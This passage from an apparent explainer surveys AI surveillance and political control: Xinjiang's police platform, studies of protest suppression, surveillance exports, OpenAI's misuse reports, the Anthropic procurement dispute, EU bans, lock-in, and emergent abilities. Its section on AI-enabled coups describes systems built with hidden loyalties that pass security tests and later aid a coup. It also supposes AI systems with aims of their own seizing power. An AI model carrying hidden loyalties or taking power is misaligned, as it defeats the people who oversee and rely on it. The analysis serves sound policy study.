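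Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that setting a threshold always involves a choice between flagging more innocent people and missing more opponents. But they go too far in treating their claim that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" as decisive, because a government doesn't need perfection. A more accurate system can both flag fewer innocent people and miss fewer opponents, although most of the people it flags will still be innocent if real opponents are very rare.

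The damage from a false alarm also depends on how the government responds. An arrest can anger a whole neighbourhood, but a second reading by a better model uses few resources, and the person never knows about it. That second reading could clear many innocent people without human reviewers, though it would help less if both models misclassified the same joke. The dilemma is therefore most serious for a government that punishes people harshly based on a score, and milder for one that uses scores to decide whom to look at more closely.

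### Obedience without accurate surveillance

Surveillance can change behaviour even when it works badly. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. Inmates would behave because the guard might be watching them. If citizens respond to AI surveillance in the same way, a government can benefit from a system that misses most of what they do.

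Schneier and Penney think this chilling effect will be the most important long-term harm of AI surveillance. They argue that surveillance, personal targeting, uncertainty and authority each make people more cautious, that the effects add up, and that AI combines all four. They also argue that societies came to accept same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana partly because some people could defy the old rules and show others that morality could change. People who expect a penalty for every breach would be less likely to do this.

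Schneier and Penney explain how the effect could work but do not measure how much caution AI adds. The claim that social progress would become "impossible" is also too strong, since both of those changes began while the behaviour was illegal. They could reply that police at the time had to rely on informers, wiretaps and paper files, and so missed most of what people did.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that fear of AI makes people censor themselves, but they call the effect a "panopticon bluff" and consider it fragile. Once people see the system make obvious mistakes, they may stop believing in it, and their fear may turn to anger. In Iran, women continued to defy the compulsory hijab rule despite street cameras that detected violations.

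The two essays disagree about how a surveillance system's mistakes affect obedience. If uncertainty makes people cautious, as Schneier and Penney argue, an unpredictable system could frighten people more than an accurate one, because even obedient citizens could not feel safe. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that punishing obedient people weakens the reason to obey. The outcome may depend on whether people can tell one another about the mistakes. Someone who is wrongly punished and hears of no similar case may become more careful, while thousands who learn that the same thing happened to others may protest together. Censorship could therefore make the system seem more capable than it is by hiding its failures. This might not work forever. East Germans knew the Stasi well enough to nickname it "Listen and Look", and they still protested in 1989.

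## How states use AI to monitor and control people now

The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police run in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. It collects data about residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Researchers know a good deal about how it worked in its early years, but much less about the systems other governments have bought since, or about whether any of them changes how people behave.

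### Xinjiang's police platform

Most of the detail comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. Because the researchers could not log in or see the central system, they learned more about what officials had to do than about how the platform chose its targets.

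The platform collects data from street cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries, electricity meters and petrol stations, where drivers must swipe their identity cards. Some checkpoints secretly record identifying numbers from people's phones. Officials add other details during home visits and street checks, such as height, blood type, car colour, bank details and religious status. The app lists 51 "suspicious" internet tools, such as WhatsApp and Skype, and 36 types of person for special attention. These include people who have returned from abroad, seldom use their front door, or collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

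Many of the triggers are ordinary events. The platform sends an alert when someone uses too much electricity, drives a car registered to somebody else, or has a phone that the system can no longer track. It also flags the relatives of people who have a new phone number or have stayed abroad for more than 30 days.

An alert gives an officer what the app calls an "investigative mission". The officer questions the person or their family, may search their phone, and chooses an explanation from a menu. For high electricity use, the choices include new appliances, renovation and "no explanation". The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, an alert can include an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

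Little of this requires advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to follow simple "if a, then b" rules, although it could not tell what the central system did with the data. Its report initially said that the app used facial recognition from the Chinese company Megvii, but the organisation later corrected this and said it had no evidence for the claim, according to an update in *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (Ordonez and Jung, 2019).

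The platform also created a lot of work, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with it. From 2014, Xinjiang had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents. In 2017, it was still dealing with the staff shortage that had limited the Stasi by hiring and conscripting more people, and it used software to direct them.

Leaked documents show that the alerts could lead to detention. According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training" camps and 706 to criminal detention. China later said that everyone in the camps had "graduated" by the end of 2019. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's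 treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Most of the leaked documents date from before 2020, so outsiders cannot say with confidence how the system selects people today.

### Whether police AI reduces protest

Authorities in Xinjiang combined software with camps, checkpoints and a huge police force, which makes it nearly impossible to isolate what the software did. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for an effect across all of China in their paper *AI-tocracy*. They took 9,267 events of local unrest (protests, demands and threats) between 2014 and 2020 from an international database of news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts and identified 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms.

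Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a large administrative district) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their new recruits worked desk jobs. This is some of the best evidence that AI can replace police labour.

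It is harder to learn whether the purchases reduced later protest. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look useless or even harmful to order. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather. Some conditions make unrest more likely, especially on days when people elsewhere in China are protesting, and police do not control the weather. If facial recognition works, weather that favours unrest should produce less of it in places where police already have more AI. In standard deviations from the average, their main estimate is:

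extra unrest per unit of favourable weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of police AI

The effect of the weather was 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI and 0.69, a quarter lower, in one with one standard deviation more. The 95 percent range for that reduction ran from almost nothing to about half. More AI and more cameras together cut the effect by more than half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference.

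Unlike the weather, police purchases are not close to random. A prefecture that buys a lot of facial recognition may also recruit more informers or detain more organisers, and those measures could be preventing protest. Beraja and colleagues found that past unrest and local leaders' career incentives did not explain the result, and that accounting for police hiring barely changed it. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no statistically significant effect. This last check is weaker than it seems, because the estimate for those bodies also pointed towards less unrest, and its difference from the police estimate could be due to chance.

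The study also counts only unrest that reached the news. If police with better technology also keep more protests out of the news, the figures could fall while protests continue. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats. On balance, the study gives moderately good evidence that facial recognition helped police suppress protest in the 2010s. It doesn't show that AI keeps the Communist Party in power, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that it does.

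The contracts also helped the companies. If a firm's first security contract followed local unrest, the firm produced about ten more software products within two years than it otherwise would have, many of them for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled.

### Cameras in Africa

The Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026), written with the African Digital Rights Network, gives the fullest account of where such exports go in Africa. It covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that these countries' governments have spent at least $2 billion in total, or about $180 million each on average, on Chinese surveillance systems for public spaces. ADF Magazine puts the total at "nearly" $2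 billion.

Chinese companies usually sell cameras, facial recognition, biometric data collection and vehicle tracking as a package, which they present as a way to modernise cities and reduce crime. The researchers found no real evidence that the systems reduce crime, iAfrica reports. They also say governments have often used the systems against opposition politicians, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists, according to the South China Morning Post. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the study, says the same in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*.

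Spending on surveillance is a poor measure of control because cameras may break, police may lack the staff to use them, and the same system can be used to find a stolen car or a protest organiser. Widely quoted counts of countries that have bought such systems were already above 100 in 2019 for "smart city" technology in general, but *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* says the counts don't show how governments use what they buy. It does find evidence that some African governments have used Chinese technology to spy on opponents and arrest protesters.

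China is not the only supplier. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) reports that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia were together spending at least $1 billion a year on digital surveillance technology from companies in the United States, Britain, China, the European Union and Israel. That figure covers more kinds of technology than the 2026 study's total, so the two do not show whether spending has risen or fallen.

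### What language models have added

Cameras and checkpoints record where people go, and almost any government could afford to use language models to read what people write. Public evidence that governments use them this way is growing, but much of it concerns plans rather than actual use.

In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users, apparently working from China, had used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media. The users said the tool looked for posts about protests in Western countries over human rights in China and sent reports to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The tool seemed to run on other companies' models, including Meta's open-weight Llama, so banning the accounts would not have disabled it.

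OpenAI reported more cases in October 2025. One user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. Another asked for plans for a tool to scan foreign social networks for political, ethnic and religious content. ChatGPT helped write about these systems but did not run them, and it is unclear from the requests whether anyone built them.

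A case from February 2026 is closer to actual use. OpenAI said that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign that used many operators and thousands of fake accounts against critics abroad. The user said the work described in the reports had already happened. But much of it was harassment and forgery carried out by people, and ChatGPT's role was closer to clerical work than to censorship.

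In December 2025, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, reported that large Chinese technology companies already use AI to censor content on their platforms and sell similar tools to other businesses, though human reviewers still handle difficult cases. It also described how Chinese police, courts and prisons use AI. State-backed researchers were still developing models to monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Some minorities have had a little protection because few censors can read their languages, and these models will remove that protection if they work.

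OpenAI's reports show that some officials and contractors want systems that combine language models with police records, and that they will use an American chatbot to help design them. The reports don't indicate how common such work is, because OpenAI sees only its own users, and the most careful officials have good reason to use a domestic model instead.

### Bought data in the United States

American agencies can get a lot of personal data without a warrant by buying it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Several agencies have interpreted the ruling as not covering location data that brokers sell to any customer. A report for the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, acknowledged that such data covers nearly everyone and can be as sensitive as information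 that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to restrict these purchases, but it did not become law.

AI makes it practical to analyse such records for millions of people. This was part of the background to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

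Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but it still barred them from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to include "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. This chronology comes from a court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

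The US defence department argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. Whether that is true depends on what counts as mass surveillance. A contract that allows only lawful uses forbids illegal spying, but it may let the government use AI to build profiles of millions of people from data it has legally bought. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this objection when he refused the department's terms.

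Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's demand. OpenAI later said it had amended its agreement to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. This concern is serious in combat but less persuasive for the analysis of Americans' data at home, where a delay while lawyers argue would seldom lead to deaths. There is also a democratic objection to letting a company decide what an elected government may do. The opposing worry is that the law was written before data could be analyzed cheaply, and that Congress has been slow to change it.

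The department had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled against the label made under a military procurement law, finding that it "constituted unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", according to EFF (2026), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the procurement law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other law covers manipulation by "any person".

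The Washington court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers and a possible military operation that Anthropic had described as a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

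Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported on 13 November that Anthropic has challenged that ruling. For now, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts. Neither court had to decide whether the department could lawfully use AI to analyse Americans' data on a large scale, and nothing in the dispute shows that it has used Claude to do so. But the second ruling makes it riskier for an AI company to refuse such work, because the government may treat a contractual limit as a security risk.

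### The European Union's bans

The European Union's AI Act has banned several uses of AI by companies and governments since February 2025, but most of the bans have important exceptions.

| Practice | What the AI Act bans | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rating people by their behaviour or character, if this leads to unfair treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life | Ratings for a specific lawful purpose, such as checking whether someone can repay a loan |
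| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Use as a general policing tool | Searches for certain victims and missing people, for suspects in listed serious crimes, and to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Predictions based only on profiling or personality | Help for a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |
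| Building facial-recognition databases | Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage | Collection aimed at particular people, if other laws permit it |

To use live facial recognition, police normally need a national law that permits it and prior approval from a court or independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which face looser rules. Police could therefore record a demonstration and identify people afterwards, provided they followed those rules and other laws on privacy and protest.

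The broadest exception is that the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. The IJOP rates people by their behaviour and sends police to those who use too much electricity, which looks very much like the social scoring the Act bans. But China describes the whole programme as counter-terrorism. A European government could try to exempt a similar system from the Act by making the same claim, and opponents would have to rely on constitutional courts and human rights law to stop it.

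### Effects on behaviour

The most direct evidence that surveillance has changed what people do comes from former residents of Xinjiang. Many told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or neighbours, or on social media. One man who had been released from detention set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, and police advised him to avoid public places. After a second alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks and gave up visiting internet cafés with a friend. Another man could not leave his home area because his identity card triggered alarms.

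These accounts are credible, and they fit the instructions in the app. But they come from people who managed to leave China and who feared camps and police as well as software. An alarm that leads to detention would frighten people even if a clerk with a paper list had set it off. The interviews therefore show how the whole system affected people, but not how much of that effect depended on AI.

People in democracies may also become more cautious when they learn about surveillance. Jon Penney, who fears that AI surveillance will chill social progress, reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped sharply after the 2013 revelations about American internet surveillance. Reading such articles was legal, and few readers can have had reason to expect arrest. However, the study concerned the effect of publicity about surveillance, and the programmes had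 been running for years before readers changed their habits.

*AI-tocracy* is still the strongest evidence about protest, and it covers facial recognition in one country before modern language models existed. No comparable result exists for the African systems, and OpenAI's reports contain almost nothing about how the people being watched responded. Researchers could learn more by comparing protest and online speech in similar cities before and after each one switched on a new system. They would need the dates when the systems actually began working, which governments seldom publish, and a record of protest that those governments had not censored.

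## Whether AI could make political control permanent

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse, quietly obstruct or change sides. Some researchers fear that AI could do enough of this work to free a ruler from depending on them. Such a regime might also survive its leader's death and pressure from abroad, and so last indefinitely. These researchers call this lock-in, meaning a political order so secure that nobody can remove it from within.

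There is good reason to think AI will make some regimes harder to overthrow. The claim that it could make them permanent requires much stronger assumptions, namely that AI can do nearly any job and that these regimes face no serious rivals.

### Orders that people can refuse

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Will tech help totalitarians?* (2021) that governments fall when a large enough share of local military power coordinates a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop people from telling one another that they would rebel. It controls schools and news media, plants spies, and watches its own officials even more closely than the public. Software that reads messages cheaply would help most with watching officials, because the government can choose the devices they use.

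Refusals to carry out orders have sometimes been decisive. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building during a coup in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within days. But people often obey. In January 2026 millions of Iranians protested across all 31 provinces, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The regime's AI cameras had not kept people off the streets, so it still needed people to suppress the protests, and it found enough who were willing.

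AI does not yet do most of the work of political repression. A language model can draw up a list of suspects but cannot search their houses or guard them in prison. Armed drones can attack a crowd, but they can't arrest anyone in it, and people still have to maintain them.

A ruler doesn't need to replace everyone, however. Suppose that holding a capital takes 100,000 armed people, and that only 20,000 of the ruler's troops would fire on a crowd. If machines let each of them do the work of five, the 20,000 are enough:

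loyal people needed = people needed without AI ÷ number of people whose work each can do with AI

The danger could therefore arrive long before robots replace every soldier. AI has probably begun to replace some police, since Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers. No one knows how far this replacement could go in a violent crisis, and the opposition may also have drones.

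### Systems loyal to one person

AI could also help someone take power in a free country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that once AI is more broadly capable than humans, a tiny group or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader, and would then need few human supporters. The head of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and later help carry out a coup. A few people in a company or government could also keep the best systems for themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over. Exclusive access could become dangerous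 first, because hacking and planning don't require robots.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against helping with coups, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several independent institutions. They want governments to limit how officials may use advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

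Buying from several suppliers seems the most dependable of these measures, because a hidden loyalty in one company's product would not affect every system. Rules on official use are weaker, since the officials who want to break them may also be in charge of enforcing them. A supplier that insists on its own limits can face retaliation, as Anthropic did. Sharing advanced systems makes a monopoly less likely, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse or steal them. Sharing them with courts, legislatures and outside auditors, but not the public, would be safest.

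Hidden loyalties threaten dictators as well. A ruler who replaces 100,000 soldiers with machines depends on the engineers who train, update and repair them. A few hundred engineers are easier to pay and watch than an army, but any one of them might be able to do far more damage than a soldier could.

The ruler also has to trust systems that nobody can fully inspect. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argues that someone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with aims of their own to seize power, because that person could not easily use humans to control them. This is a good reason to doubt that the ruler would stay in charge, but an overconfident leader might try anyway, and a failed attempt could leave the AI systems in control.

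### Why earlier totalitarian regimes did not last

Totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life, have typically fallen through war, resistance or failed succession, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession matters most. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), argues that Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, but their successors were less committed to totalitarianism. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. In the 1980s Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

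Caplan thinks these systems ended because new leaders lost faith in them, mainly after seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He rejects the explanation that the systems had stopped working, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. A regime can cut off contact with other countries, as North Korea has, but then it learns little from abroad and may eventually become too weak to defend itself. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A world government would not face it, because there would be no other countries to compare it with or defend it against.

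On this account, better surveillance of the public adds little. The real threat to the regime is a secret sceptic in the party who rises to the top. Caplan worried more about brain scans that could expose such people, genetic screening that could exclude them, and drugs or treatments that could keep a dictator alive. He also gave odds that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more:

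| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These are one economist's self-described guesses, made before modern AI. His estimate depends heavily on whether rival states survive. Their disappearance raises it 250-fold, while the choice between free and regulated screening changes it about threefold. His odds also imply that he put the chance of a single world government at no more than about 20 percent, since a higher chance alone would push his overall estimate above 5 percent.

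How reassuring Caplan's history is depends on how much luck was involved. In a 2005 post on Econlib, he wrote that if the quick end of totalitarianism was luck, future dictators could learn from it and extend their rule indefinitely. He thinks the Politburo could have prevented the Soviet collapse by considering only hard-liners for leader. That may be harder than he suggests, because an ambitious sceptic has a strong incentive to pose as a hard-liner until he is chosen.

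### Whether AI could solve the problem of succession

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make it feasible for a regime to staff itself with machines that keep the founder's aims, so that no official secretly doubts them. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution could store detailed instructions, keep copies in many places and correct any errors in them. Its AI staff would not grow old or try to change the system.

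Storing the founder's aims perfectly does not ensure that the staff will keep following them. An AI system that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns could change its aims. Forethought suggests restarting an original version for important decisions, or letting several systems with different experiences vote. Voting works well against random mistakes. If each of five systems is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time:

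10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

If all five have the same flaw, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time. Forethought says that if problems persist, a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from situations they handle badly, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy or technology.

Hanson is unconvinced, pointing out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, that nations and firms can outlive all their members and still change their values. He adds that software can also last forever, but it "consistently rots". These warnings are useful, but people usually change firms and software on purpose, while the institution Forethought describes would exist to prevent change. Forethought concedes that people currently know less about predicting and controlling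 advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans.

Rival states are a bigger obstacle. Forethought claims that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. It presents this as feasible but does not say it is likely. One country with an AI police force would have far less backing. AI officials might not lose faith in the regime when they saw how foreigners lived, which would weaken what Caplan considers the main cause of reform. But foreign armies and better foreign technology would still threaten the regime.

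One country could remove its rivals if it gained a large enough lead in AI. Caplan thought it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough, and the short gap between the best closed and open-weight models supports his view. But a lead of a few months might matter much more if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance of such an "intelligence explosion" beginning within ten years at more than one in three.

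A regime could last a very long time even without removing its rivals. If it has a constant chance *h* of falling each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − h)ⁿ. A regime with a 2 percent annual risk lasts 50 years on average. If AI reduced the risk to 0.2 percent, the average would be 500 years, long enough to ruin the lives of many generations. To have at least an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the regime would need to keep its annual risk below about 0.07 percent, even during wars, economic crises and software updates.

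### Watching everyone to prevent mass destruction

Fear of lock-in is a reason to limit government surveillance, but fear of AI-assisted violence may lead people to accept more of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of this conflict in his 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis. As Nielsen (2023) recounts, Bostrom suggests that continued technological progress may make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts or force one another to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some will want to cause destruction.

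Bostrom asks what would happen if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. Governments could not restrict materials that are in every home. If they censored the method, someone could rediscover it, and punishment would not deter people who were willing to die. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. The only general protection would be to catch attackers while they were preparing. Every country would have to take part, because an attacker could prepare in any country that refused.

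Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a device everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the recording and may question the wearer or send police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers for abuse. He calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global economic output.

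Bostrom does not recommend the tag. A critic in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* acknowledges that Bostrom argues only "pro tanto", meaning he gives a reason for surveillance that other reasons may outweigh. Bostrom notes that the same powers could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end if the wrong people captured a world government.

Bostrom's hypothesis may be false. Hanson writes in his own *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he has never seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warns that societies may make bad policy by planning around very unlikely extremes. Bostrom's defenders can correctly reply that a sudden discovery might come without a prior trend, but governments would then have to build the system without evidence that they needed it.

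*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that technological development need not simply continue. The first objection helps only if the weapon is hard to make, because one person could cause a catastrophe with a weapon that is easy enough to make. The second is stronger, because slowing research on a particular dangerous technology would restrict far fewer people than monitoring everyone. Bostrom supports slowing such research but doubts that it would be enough.

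Caplan's objection is that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government that turns totalitarian. The trade-off is easier to see in symbols. Let *q* be the chance that a weapon like Bostrom's appears, *r* the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that surveillance would bring if it did, and *t* the chance of lasting tyranny that the surveillance adds. If the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance reduces the overall danger only when:

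q × r > t

If the scheme required a world government, Caplan's odds would put *t* at almost 25 percent, so *q* would have to be at least that high even if the surveillance worked perfectly. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than tyranny would accept a lower *q*. Nobody has reliable estimates of these quantities, but the comparison shows why a frightening weapon is not enough to justify the tag. The tag would also do little to restrain the people who control it, who could commit violence on a much larger scale than most of the people they watch.

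### Requiring AI companies to scan conversations

Governments already face a milder version of this choice. AI companies can read most of what people write to their chatbots, and OpenAI refers some users to the police under its own rules. A law could require every company to scan all conversations for signs of planned violence and report the users, and the scanning would cost little. The Tumbler Ridge case is a strong argument for some legal duty, because a private company decided on its own whether to tell the police about an account it had banned.

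The first difficulty is the number of innocent people who would be flagged. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a 99 percent accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one in 1,000 people flagged would be dangerous. At the same rates, a chatbot with 800 million users would produce about eight million false alarms. Even if further checks cleared most of them, armed police acting on the rest could arrive at the homes of novelists, or of troubled people who would never have hurt anyone.

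Scanning would also change what people write. Someone with violent thoughts might stop confiding in a chatbot that could have discouraged them, and a careful attacker could use an open-weight model on their own computer. Scanning would mostly catch careless people, which is still a benefit because several of the documented attackers used ordinary accounts.

A government that wanted to catch the careful ones too would have to put scanning software on people's own devices (client-side scanning). Barez and colleagues report that hundreds of academics and technical experts consider this incompatible with privacy and the presumption of innocence. Scanning conversations with an ordinary chatbot is less intrusive because the company already has the text, but the objection about the presumption of innocence still applies because the company would be searching everyone without any reason to suspect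 them.

An official could easily redirect a scanning system by changing its instruction from "find people planning an attack" to "find people planning a protest", and the users would not notice. Outside supervision has often been poor, even in democracies. Barez and colleagues write that British and French laws on bulk interception kept oversight bodies from inspecting the raw data, and that Dutch legislators learned about a secret system for scoring welfare recipients only after leaks.

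Bostrom's argument cannot justify such a law at present, because it depends on a city-destroying weapon that almost anyone could make. None of the documented attacks by chatbot users came close to that scale. A duty to report a specific, credible threat that a company's staff have already found is easier to defend than a duty to search every conversation, but a company could avoid it by not looking. Lawmakers could require a basic level of review without requiring automatic reports. They could also require police to get a court's approval before learning a user's identity, except in an emergency.

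## Why the abilities of the next AI system are hard to predict

A duty to report threats, like any other rule about AI misuse, has to work for systems that do not exist yet. Developers can predict fairly well how much better their next model will be on average, but are much worse at predicting which new things it will be able to do.

The idea that the next AI system's abilities are hard to predict comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic. Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and researchers call their average error the loss. The loss falls along a regular curve, known as a scaling law, as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Before paying for an expensive training run, a company can therefore estimate how far it will reduce the loss.

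Particular abilities can improve abruptly as models grow. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1 percent of the time. A version with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and the full version, with 175 billion, got 80 percent right. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season on average. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change abruptly while average performance changes smoothly.

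Ganguli and colleagues also explained why a model's abilities could still surprise people even if every ability grew smoothly. People can ask a model about anything, so some of its abilities stay unknown until someone asks for them. For example, they asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend. Nobody had built the models for that, and they think nobody should use them for it. Testers can only check for abilities they have thought of, and an attacker may think of others.

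### Whether the jumps are real

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called these jumps emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They collected dozens of examples. In a typical one, models did no better than chance until their training used more than a certain amount of computation, and then improved sharply.

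An AI system's failure at a task can mislead experts about what later systems will be able to do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without major changes to that design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has *n* steps, and a model has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, independently of the others. Then:

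chance of getting every step right = pⁿ

For a task with 32 steps, this gives:

| Chance of success at each step | Average number of errors in 32 steps | Chance of completing all 32 without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3% |
| 95% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 72% |

A researcher who counts errors sees gradual progress down the table, but one who counts only perfect runs sees almost none until the ability seems to appear suddenly.

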